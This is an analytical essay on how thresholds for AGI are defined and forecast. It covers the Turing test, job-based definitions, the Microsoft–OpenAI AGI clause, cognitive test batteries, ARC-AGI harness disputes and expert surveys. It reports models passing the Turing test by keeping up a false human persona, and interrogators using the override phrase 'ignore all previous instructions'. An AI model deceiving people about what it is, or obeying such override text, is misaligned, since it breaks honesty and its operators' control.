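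Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't explain the whole result. The machine was competing with a real person each time, so to win more than half its games it had to seem more human than most of the people it faced. This is a good answer to anyone who says the interrogators were just gullible, but it doesn't show that the machine was as intelligent as those people, because a machine can seem human without being as capable. Jones and Bergen also wonder whether the human witnesses would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

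### Failing with too much ability

A capable machine can fail the test for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A language model with no instructions would probably fail at once by admitting that it is an AI, because companies train their chatbots to do so. A model may also fail by knowing too much. Interrogators found ignorance to be one of the most reliable clues, since a witness who didn't know something that any AI should know was usually human. Accordingly, the persona prompt in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes the model as lacking expansive knowledge of the world.

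Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He adds that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what appearing human requires. This may be a real weakness, but it is a narrow one, and a model that could do every office job would need to overcome it only to pass the test.

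To win, Kurzweil needs a system that will lie about itself for hours to judges who are trying to catch it. The rules allow invented life stories, and a team could train or instruct a model to tell them. But an ordinary commercial chatbot would probably lose, however able it was, so a failure in 2029 might mean only that nobody built an entrant for the contest.

### Could the designers have foreseen this?

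Turing, Kurzweil and Kapor foresaw much of this without knowing the technology. Turing realised that a machine might have to hide its skill at arithmetic, and Kurzweil realised that it would have to defend a false biography. Kurzweil and Kapor also knew that brief chats could fool people, and they guarded against this with long interviews, unfamiliar foils and a ranking. The problem had been evident since the 1960s, when people attributed human qualities to the program ELIZA.

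Turing was less successful in predicting how machines would play. He thought a machine was unlikely to gain much from any strategy other than imitating a person's natural answers. Goostman, which evaded questions and claimed an age that excused its mistakes, shows that another strategy can help. Turing also expected that a machine would need broad intellectual ability to converse well enough to pass. Whether it does depends on how it produces its answers, and nobody in 1950 could have examined a program that had learned from billions of pages of human writing.

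The right length for the test depends on the technology too. Two hours would expose a program that loses track of the conversation, as Goostman did within minutes. A model that can keep the whole conversation in memory might not have this weakness, and then the extra time helps only if judges know what other weaknesses to look for. Kurzweil and Kapor had to choose a duration before they could know which kind of machine would enter.

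Leaving the questions open is a partial remedy, because judges in 2029 can use whatever people have learned about machines by then. In the San Diego experiment, the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a common way of getting a language model to drop its assigned role. Nobody would have put that instruction on a list of questions in 2002. The drawback is that the standard depends on what the judges know, so the same machine could pass before they learn such a trick and fail afterwards without becoming any less intelligent.

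Some of the bet's wording is already outdated. It requires judges and foils whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, even through "the use of an external computer". Read literally, that could exclude anyone who relies on a chatbot at work. Kurzweil and Kapor could easily agree to fix this under the amendment clause. They would find it harder to agree to pass an able machine that admits it is a machine, or to fail a machine with a clever persona, because either change could decide who wins.

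## Can the threshold be set by the work machines can do?

A capable machine can fail the Turing test by admitting that it is a machine. A threshold based on work avoids this problem, because an employer can judge whether accounts were checked correctly regardless of what checked them. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test".

### Three definitions based on work

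To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the proposal at length. Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of these jobs machines could do acceptably. He gave 22 examples from America's Job Bank, including paralegal, dishwasher, marriage counsellor and roofer's helper. According to his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), the full list has more than 1,500 jobs.

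Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs. Humans do them collectively, but no one person could do all 1,500. Nilsson also wrote of "programs", so a separate program for each job would apparently pass, even if none of them could do a second job. He didn't specify what counts as acceptable work, or whether the machine must cost less than the worker. The result also depends on whether jobs or tasks are counted. A machine that could do nine tenths of the tasks in every job, but no whole job, would score zero on a count of jobs and 90% on a count of tasks.

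The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could mean most jobs, most working hours or most wages, and a machine could meet one of these standards without meeting the others. The charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts, or whether "humans" are average people or those who do the job for a living. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* takes the definition to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. "Almost any" is much stricter than "most", which 51% would satisfy.

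OpenAI's definition also requires autonomy. Sarma and colleagues propose a similar definition but give autonomy less weight and emphasise measurable performance. A system that did excellent work under constant supervision might therefore meet their definition but not OpenAI's.

This vagueness matters because the charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project with the right values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To know when the promise applies, somebody has to forecast when AGI will be built, though the charter defines it only loosely.

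METR's *AGI*, a short briefing, defines the term as AI that can take over the great bulk of non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last for months. This settles two of the open questions by making experts the human baseline and leaving out physical work. But many jobs combine physical and non-physical work, such as that of a home health aide, who lifts patients and keeps records. The definition is also slow to test. Comparing a machine with an expert on twenty three-month projects would take five years of expert labour, and its developer might have replaced the model before the results came in.

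A machine that could do every office job in Nilsson's sample but nothing physical would fail his test. At least eight of the 22 jobs are mainly manual, so it could do at most 14, or 64%. It might meet OpenAI's definition, depending on how one counts, and it would meet METR's if it worked at expert level and could manage long projects.

### The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract that depended on the meaning of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". Under one clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces the wording from 2019 until it disappeared.

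The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) shows that the contract's definition of AGI is almost the same as the charter's. The main difference is that the contract refers to "a highly autonomous system" where the charter has "systems". A strict reading of the singular would exclude a collection of specialised programs that outperformed people only together. OpenAI alone could decide whether AGI had arrived, and according to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might do so too early.

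A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial measure. The companies didn't publish it, but The Information, a technology news site, described it from documents OpenAI had given to investors, and The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises that account. OpenAI's systems had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

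The $100 billion figure came from a cap on what investors could earn, not from an estimate of what a human-level machine would earn. Profit also depends on prices, costs and competition. A company with a human-level machine might earn very little if three rivals sold equally good ones, while a company with a popular but limited product might eventually earn $100 billion. The systems also only needed "the ability to generate" the profits, so someone would still have had to judge when they had it. OpenAI was making a loss at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

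In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, so the companies had already begun to use dates instead of AGI to decide when rights ended. The agreement also set computing thresholds that would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, but the announcement gave no figures for them.

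The companies named no panel members and published no definition or criteria, as The Decoder pointed out in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. Both chief executives had recently belittled the term. Altman had called it "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said that for a company to claim its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged.

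Two months later, in April 2026, Microsoft announced a rewritten agreement. OpenAI continues to share revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause is dead, and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* describes the phrase as an apparent reference to the clause. Willison's inference seems sound, because none of the rights and payments in the announcement depends on AGI any longer.

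This is only weak evidence that nobody can define AGI well enough for a contract, because the companies also had commercial reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI, for example, gained the freedom to sell through other cloud providers. Still, both companies had billions of dollars at stake and good reason to want a workable definition, and they ended up using calendar dates instead.

### When the list of work changes

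The tasks that count as "most economically valuable work" change over time, partly because of the machines themselves. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to other tasks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), calling humans "a moving target". Hernández-Orallo, writing for the OECD, observes that where AI has had an important impact, people now do different tasks, many of them new, such as setting goals, monitoring AI systems and preparing training material.

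An invented example shows how much this can matter. At the end of 2018, someone lists 100 equally valuable jobs, none of which a machine can do. Machines then learn ten more of the listed jobs every year. One copy of the list never changes. At the end of each year, an editor replaces a tenth of the jobs machines can do on a second copy, and half of those on a third, with new jobs that only people can do. The table shows how many jobs on each list machines can do at the end of each year, just before the editing.

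| Year | Frozen list | A tenth replaced yearly | Half replaced yearly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2020 | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| 2021 | 30 | 27 | 18 |
| 2022 | 40 | 34 | 19 |
| 2023 | 50 | 41 | 19 |
| 2024 | 60 | 47 | 20 |
| 2025 | 70 | 52 | 20 |

Machines can do most of the frozen list in 2024 and most of the slowly changing list in 2025. On the fast-changing list they never get past 20 jobs, because at that point the editor each year removes ten of the jobs they can do, as many as they learn. In general, the count levels off at the number of jobs machines learn each year divided by the fraction of the list replaced each year, which here is 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20.

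So the changing list is a serious problem only if new kinds of work replace old ones quickly compared with the machines' progress. If they appear slowly, the date of reaching the threshold moves by a year or so. A forecaster who uses an updated list must predict both rates, and the objection about unknown technology applies here because new jobs will tend to appear where machines are weak. Nobody can predict those weaknesses without knowing something about the machines.

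A frozen list of occupations avoids the problem. A suitable one is the classification that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for its employment projections, which dates from 2018, the year of OpenAI's charter. The forecaster would also have to freeze the work each job involves, because a proofreader who now checks a machine's corrections has the same title as before but does different work. The value of each job would have to stay at its 2018 level too. Otherwise, cheap machine proofreading would make proofreading count for less just when machines had learned to do it.

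Researchers can test machines against detailed lists of this kind. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), at MIT, derived more than 3,000 tasks from O*NET, a US government database of what each job involves, and collected over 17,000 evaluations from workers in those jobs. They chose text-based tasks, which language models can attempt, so passing 60% of them would not show that a model could do 60% of all work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes a measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI, but it can't serve as a threshold because it ranks occupations against one another, and the ranking could stay the same even if machines became twice as good at everything.

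If the list is frozen, passing it means less as time goes on. A list of American jobs frozen in 1800 would have been mostly farm work. Machines now do most of the ploughing, sowing and threshing, and nobody regards a combine harvester as AGI. OpenAI's condition of high autonomy would exclude a harvester with a driver, but removing the driver wouldn't bring it much closer to general intelligence. Similarly, a machine that could do most of the work of 2018 might arrive when people had plenty of valuable work that it couldn't do. The forecaster could still claim to have predicted something definite, but it might no longer be what people meant by human-level intelligence.

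### Would crossing the threshold change the economy?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no level of machine ability marks a sudden change in the economy. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bombs, whose explosions were unmistakable and whose use helped end the war quickly. Before AI transforms an industry, companies have to develop products, train their staff and reorganise, and governments have to change laws. With electricity, computing and the internet, this took decades. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and it was remarkable because it lasted.

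Narayanan and Kapoor think the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter describes the state of the world rather than a property of a machine. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't allow however capable the AI is. Until employers have used a system widely, nobody can be sure that it could do their work, so people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. This is a strong argument against using the charter's definition to date an invention, because the date would depend on laws and employers' decisions as well as on engineering. The argument applies less to Nilsson's wording, which concerns what programs are able to do. But evaluators would then need realistic trials of whole jobs, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can reproduce the messiness of real work well enough.

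Machines that outperform people also wouldn't necessarily put them out of work. *Robo Habilis* appeals to the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as their relative strengths differ. People could keep doing the work where their disadvantage was smallest. But the principle doesn't guarantee them a living wage, and the article quotes Robin Hanson on the prospect of machines doing almost all jobs for less than a person needs to survive.

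The MIT study offers some support for Narayanan and Kapoor, as it found little sign of abilities surging over small groups of tasks. But steady improvement can still have sudden effects. A shop still needs its one bookkeeper when a machine can do nineteen of the job's twenty tasks, but may not once the machine can do all twenty. Todd similarly argues for setting the threshold at the human level, because AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while AI that can do almost everything they can is more like an addition to the workforce. Such AI could also do some of the work that slows adoption, such as developing products, though it couldn't change the law.

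The best reply is to name a particular kind of work. Toner (2026) recommends that anyone who predicts an abrupt change say which milestone will trigger it and why. One of her examples is fully automated AI research. The AI Futures forecasters use a similar milestone, an "automated coder" that could replace all the software engineers at a company building AGI. Slow adoption is a weaker objection to these milestones, because the company that builds the system can use it at once, whether or not other firms adopt it.

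Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about this case. They expect the cost of computing and the need for real-world data to limit how fast AI can improve AI, but they want early warning systems in case it happens quickly. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this possibility, since machines might automate AI research long before or long after they can do most jobs. This is a good reason for a separate AI research threshold, though it too would need a description of the work as of a fixed date, because researchers' jobs change as machines take over the coding.

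## Can the threshold be set by tests of ability?

Jobs change whenever machines take over part of them, but the abilities people use in their jobs, such as remembering and reasoning, change much more slowly. A test of ability is meant to measure these abilities directly. Psychologists have given people such tests for over a century, so a forecaster can use their tests and their records of how people score.

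### Levels based on percentiles

The best-known scale is the six "Levels of AGI" that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out in *Position* (2023). It grades a system's performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, separately from its generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it performs that well.

| Level | Performance required |
| --- | --- |
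| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A machine must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level as a general system. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so the researchers rated them "Emerging AGI". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) classifies the Go program AlphaGo as a Virtuoso at one narrow task.

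The scale in "Levels of AGI" is harder to meet than it looks because it compares machines only with adults who are skilled at the task. For English writing, the paper uses only adults who are literate and fluent in English. Someone who is skilled at 20 of 100 tasks and a beginner at the other 80 would fall below the median skilled adult on at least 80 of them. An ordinary person therefore falls far short of "Competent AGI".

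A forecaster can use the levels to say which threshold a predicted date refers to. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas's claim that language models are already AGI at Emerging. They place Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, at Competent, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Virtuoso. The Virtuoso placement is debatable, because a system that beats the median worker might satisfy the charter's wording, and such a system would be closer to Competent.

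The scale only outlines a threshold. As Scientific American noted, the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish human skill levels. It also has only two categories of breadth, narrow and general, with no category between them for a machine that is Competent at 40 tasks out of 100. Aguilera Briones adds that there is no set procedure for revising the levels or the choice of tests, and that both remain linked to the company that wrote the proposal.

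In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which fills in some of the gaps. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. An evaluator gives the machine and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and reports the percentage of people the machine beats on each faculty.

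A machine that beat the human median on all ten tests would do something most people can't. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would do it. The real share is higher because people who score well on one test tend to score well on the others.

The human baseline has also changed, from adults who have the relevant skill to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Suppose one adult in 200 is a doctor. On a test of medical knowledge, a machine could beat 99% of the new sample without beating any doctors, whereas under the 2023 scheme it would have to beat half the doctors to count as Competent. The company's two scales could therefore give the same machine very different grades. The newer scale also lacked many of its tests when it appeared. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition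 and social cognition.

### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* goes further by setting a pass mark of 100%, the score at which a system matches the paper's baseline of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists developed by looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well.

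The total score is the sum of the scores for ten abilities, each worth up to 10%. The researchers split each ability's 10% among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth 2% for deduction, 4% for induction, 2% for understanding what other people believe, 1% for planning and 1% for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 scored 2%, 2%, 2%, 1% and 0% on these skills, in that order, for a total of 7% out of 10%.

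| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

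Both models scored zero for storing new memories, which the battery measures with tasks such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Both scored 4% for retrieval because they produced ideas quickly, but they got no points for accuracy because they often made up facts.

A later model can't raise this total by improving in areas where GPT-5 already had full marks, such as mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but that would add nothing to the total. The 43 points GPT-5 missed are all in other abilities, including ten in memory storage. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists many results for Astra but notes that nobody has directly evaluated it on some of the other dimensions researchers have proposed.

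The battery is a set of task descriptions with examples, and people grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this approach because developers can train a model to pass any fixed set of questions. They accepted looser wording, which may lead two graders to score the same system differently, so that a pass would keep its meaning over time. The open questions in a Turing test involve the same trade-off.

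### Does the total depend on the weights?

The overall score weights ten abilities equally, and other weights would change it a great deal. GPT-5 would score 90% if only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning counted, and 28% if only working memory, speed, and the two kinds of long-term memory did. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend reporting all ten scores because the total can hide a serious weakness. For example, a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

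Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging itself, because it lets a strength make up for a missing ability. He replaces it with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The s values are the ten scores as fractions of full marks. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p falls, the weakest scores count for more. At p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's falls from 58% (the total he uses) to 24%.

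The method is sensitive to GPT-5's one zero. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth. With the ten scores in the table, that makes GPT-5's geometric mean about 15%. Using a thousandth instead would make it 31%. His combined score would rise less, from 24% to about 28%. He also supports the 24% by noting that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a separate reasoning test. This is weak support, because leading models' scores on that test rose above 90% within a year.

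If the pass mark is 100%, however, the choice of average doesn't affect the threshold, because a system scores 100% on any of these averages only if it gets full marks in every ability. The dispute is about how to describe a system that scores lower. The choice would affect the threshold if someone lowered the pass mark to 90%. They might want to, since 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the battery, and few well-educated adults would get full marks.

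### General across which tasks?

Choosing weights is a small case of a wider problem. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar argues that no system is general in itself, only in relation to a distribution of tasks, which says how often each task comes up. His definition of AGI also specifies a family of tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of computing, time and tools. A machine must then satisfy nine conditions, among them learning new tasks, combining skills and coping with altered versions of a task. The first condition is breadth:

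P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over tasks drawn at random from the distribution, θ is the pass mark for one task, and δ is the share of tasks a system may fail.

If 10% failures are allowed, a machine that passes 90 of 100 equally common tasks satisfies the breadth condition. If the ten tasks it fails come up twice as often as the others, they make up 20/110, or 18%, and it doesn't. Majumdar's first theorem is that two task distributions can lead to opposite verdicts in this way. His proof puts all the weight on either a task the machine does well or one it does badly, then sets pass marks between the two scores. This doesn't show that the machine satisfies all nine conditions when the weight is on the task it does well, but the conclusion about breadth is clearly right.

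One exception is a machine that passes every task in the family. It satisfies the breadth condition however often each task comes up, for the same reason that the choice of average doesn't matter when every score is 100%.

Several of Majumdar's stronger claims go beyond his proofs. He writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can take away a machine's AGI status. But his proof requires moving weight onto a task the machine fails, and the amount moved must be more than δ, the share of failures allowed. Suppose the limit is 10% and the machine currently fails 4% of the time. More than 6% of the weight would have to move before the machine exceeded the limit. A tiny change is enough only if the machine is already at the limit. Another theorem holds that a machine can't count as robust if any altered tasks make it do worse, but one step in the proof requires 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which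 is true only if no failures are allowed.

He also argues that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible machine, whether it is an AGI. His argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no program can correctly answer, for every program, a given question about what that program does, unless the answer is always the same. But the theorem covers programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's machines must stay within a budget. With 100 tasks and a time limit, an evaluator can run the machine and count the tasks it passes. An endless family of tasks might still make the question undecidable, but that would need a different proof. Evaluators also rarely need certainty about every possible machine. If a machine passes 950 of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks, its true success rate is probably within about 1.5 percentage points of 95%.

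Majumdar calls AGI timelines "category errors", but his argument applies only to those that leave out the distribution of tasks and how performance will be judged. Forecasters who write down their tasks, weights and pass marks have done most of what he asks, and their prediction has a definite meaning even if they chose them badly.

### Tests designed for people

Even a fully specified battery of tests may measure the wrong thing in a machine. Like a bar exam, it relies on the correlation between human abilities, which many psychologists attribute to a general factor, "g". The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that he disputes this and regards such tests as snapshots of a culture. *A Definition of AGI* gives calculus 2% of its score, but Lupyan noted that passing calculus was "completely outside the realm of possibility" for people a few centuries ago.

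Abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, a combination that would be worrying in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities separately, so they don't have to infer a machine's memory from its mathematics. But each score still comes from a sample of questions. A person who answers a few history questions well probably knows more history, but that inference is less secure for a machine that may have trained on similar questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions to check for this.

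A harder problem is that psychologists identified these abilities by looking for differences between people. That method would miss any ability that all healthy adults have to about the same degree, such as remembering a request two hours later. A machine could lack such an ability and still do well on every test in the battery.

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly admit to other limits. They say that the battery's examples are in English and not culturally neutral, and that it covers only selected areas of knowledge. Burnell and colleagues come closer to the objection, because they think some aspects of human cognition may not be relevant to machines and that machines probably have processes people lack. They had to add "text perception" to their list because language models take in text without seeing or hearing it. They also say that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty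 affects real work. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, would rather measure results, such as how deep a plan a system can carry out and how much economic work it does. Measuring results brings back the difficulties of a threshold based on work.

Designers can correct a battery of tests once they know how machines fail. Hendrycks and colleagues give 4% of the total score for not inventing facts, a well-known fault of language models. Someone adapting intelligence tests for machines in 1990 would probably not have thought of it, because people who take such tests usually know when they don't know an answer. The objection about unknown technology has some force here, because a battery fixed too early will probably miss the weaknesses that matter most.

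### ARC-AGI and the learning of new skills

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different remedy, which was to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he argued that ordinary benchmarks measure skill itself, which a developer can instil with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. Such a measure would suit a threshold fixed in advance, because the designer needn't guess which skills future machines will have practised.

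His tests are called ARC-AGI, and an organisation called ARC Prize runs them. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, is interactive. A system has to explore an unfamiliar environment without instructions, work out the goal and plan its actions.

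| Test | Date | Leading score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | About 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's adapter | September 2026 | 99.9% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost zero to nearly full marks in 14 months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 did the same in about six. A low score when a test is released is therefore a poor guide to how far away human-level intelligence is. First scores are low partly because test designers choose tasks that are easy for people and hard for current systems, as Burnell and colleagues also recommend.

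High scores are ambiguous too. Once a puzzle format is public, developers can train on thousands of similar puzzles they have made, so the test again measures some of the skill gained through training that Chollet wanted to exclude. An interactive test gives better evidence of efficiency because evaluators can count moves. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. But AGI Society reports that ARC Prize warns against treating a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI.

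### Which of Astra's scores counts?

The two September scores for ARC-AGI-3 come from the same model run in different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it tasks, tools and memory during a test. ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's model the same way. The adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to keep Astra's reasoning state from one request to the next. An interactive test involves many requests in a row, and a system that loses its reasoning after each one presumably has to work out again what it had already understood about the environment. With the adapter, the unsolved share fell from 37.3% to 0.1%.

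One can defend either figure. People keep their train of thought between moves, so the standard harness arguably imposes a handicap that no human player has. But companies' models can be compared fairly only under the same conditions, and ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. Burnell and colleagues had recommended testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, which favours the higher figure if the adapter's features are part of what customers use. They conceded that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent.

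That recommendation came out in the same month as ARC-AGI-3, but it was general advice, not a rule of the test. ARC Prize's like-for-like rule settles how to rank models but not which score would amount to human-level intelligence, because ARC Prize never made any score on the test a condition for AGI. If a forecaster had written in March 2026 that AGI would have arrived once a model scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3, the condition would have been met in September with one harness but not with the other.

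The forecaster could have prevented this without foreseeing the adapter, by requiring either the same software for every model or the software each company sells with its model. Choosing sensibly between these rules is easier if the forecaster knows that models reason at length before they act, and that the surrounding software can keep or discard that reasoning. People knew this in March 2026, but they could not have learned it from a model in 2019, when Chollet proposed the approach, because no such model existed.

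## How much do predicted dates depend on the threshold chosen?

In September 2026, whether a model had met a condition could depend on the forecaster's choice of harness. In a longer forecast, the choice of threshold can move the date by decades, because some conditions are much harder to meet than others. But forecasters also disagree about how fast machines are improving, and readers can't tell from a list of dates whether the spread comes from that disagreement or from the thresholds.

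### Predictions from 1965 to 2012

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Minsky's 1970 list, which ranged from reading Shakespeare to playing office politics, described a machine with the general intelligence of an average person. Life magazine reported that he expected such a machine in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. Simon's threshold was harder to meet, since no average person can do every job, and his date of 1985 was later than the latest date reported for Minsky's, 1978.

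Both predictions missed by so much that different wording would not have made them correct. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018, 33 years after Simon's deadline. The median answer was that machines could feasibly do 21.5% of the tasks people do for pay.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which they reduced to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts chose similar dates, and predictions current in 2012 looked much like those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just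 before they would otherwise die.

Some people in the collection had predicted partial or superhuman AI rather than human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala used those dates unaltered, reasoning that there were few of them and about equal numbers of each kind. Their study therefore can't show how dates vary with the threshold. But if people with different thresholds in mind keep predicting that theirs will be met in about twenty years, they probably aren't working out the date from the threshold.

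### Every task, or every occupation?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, comes closer to an experiment on wording. In autumn 2023, the group surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked 774 about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation's work better and more cheaply than human workers. It told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

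Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

All four surveys in the series show such a gap. The 2016 figure for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation 122 years away. The last column divides the wait for occupations by the wait for tasks.

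| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation | Gap | Ratio of waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap in years has shrunk since 2022, but only because both waits have. In proportion it has grown slightly.

AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the survey's 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024, and that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The 2042 estimate therefore predates the models of 2025 and 2026.

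### Why the two answers differ

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers to the two questions are so far apart, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or ignored the instruction about adoption.

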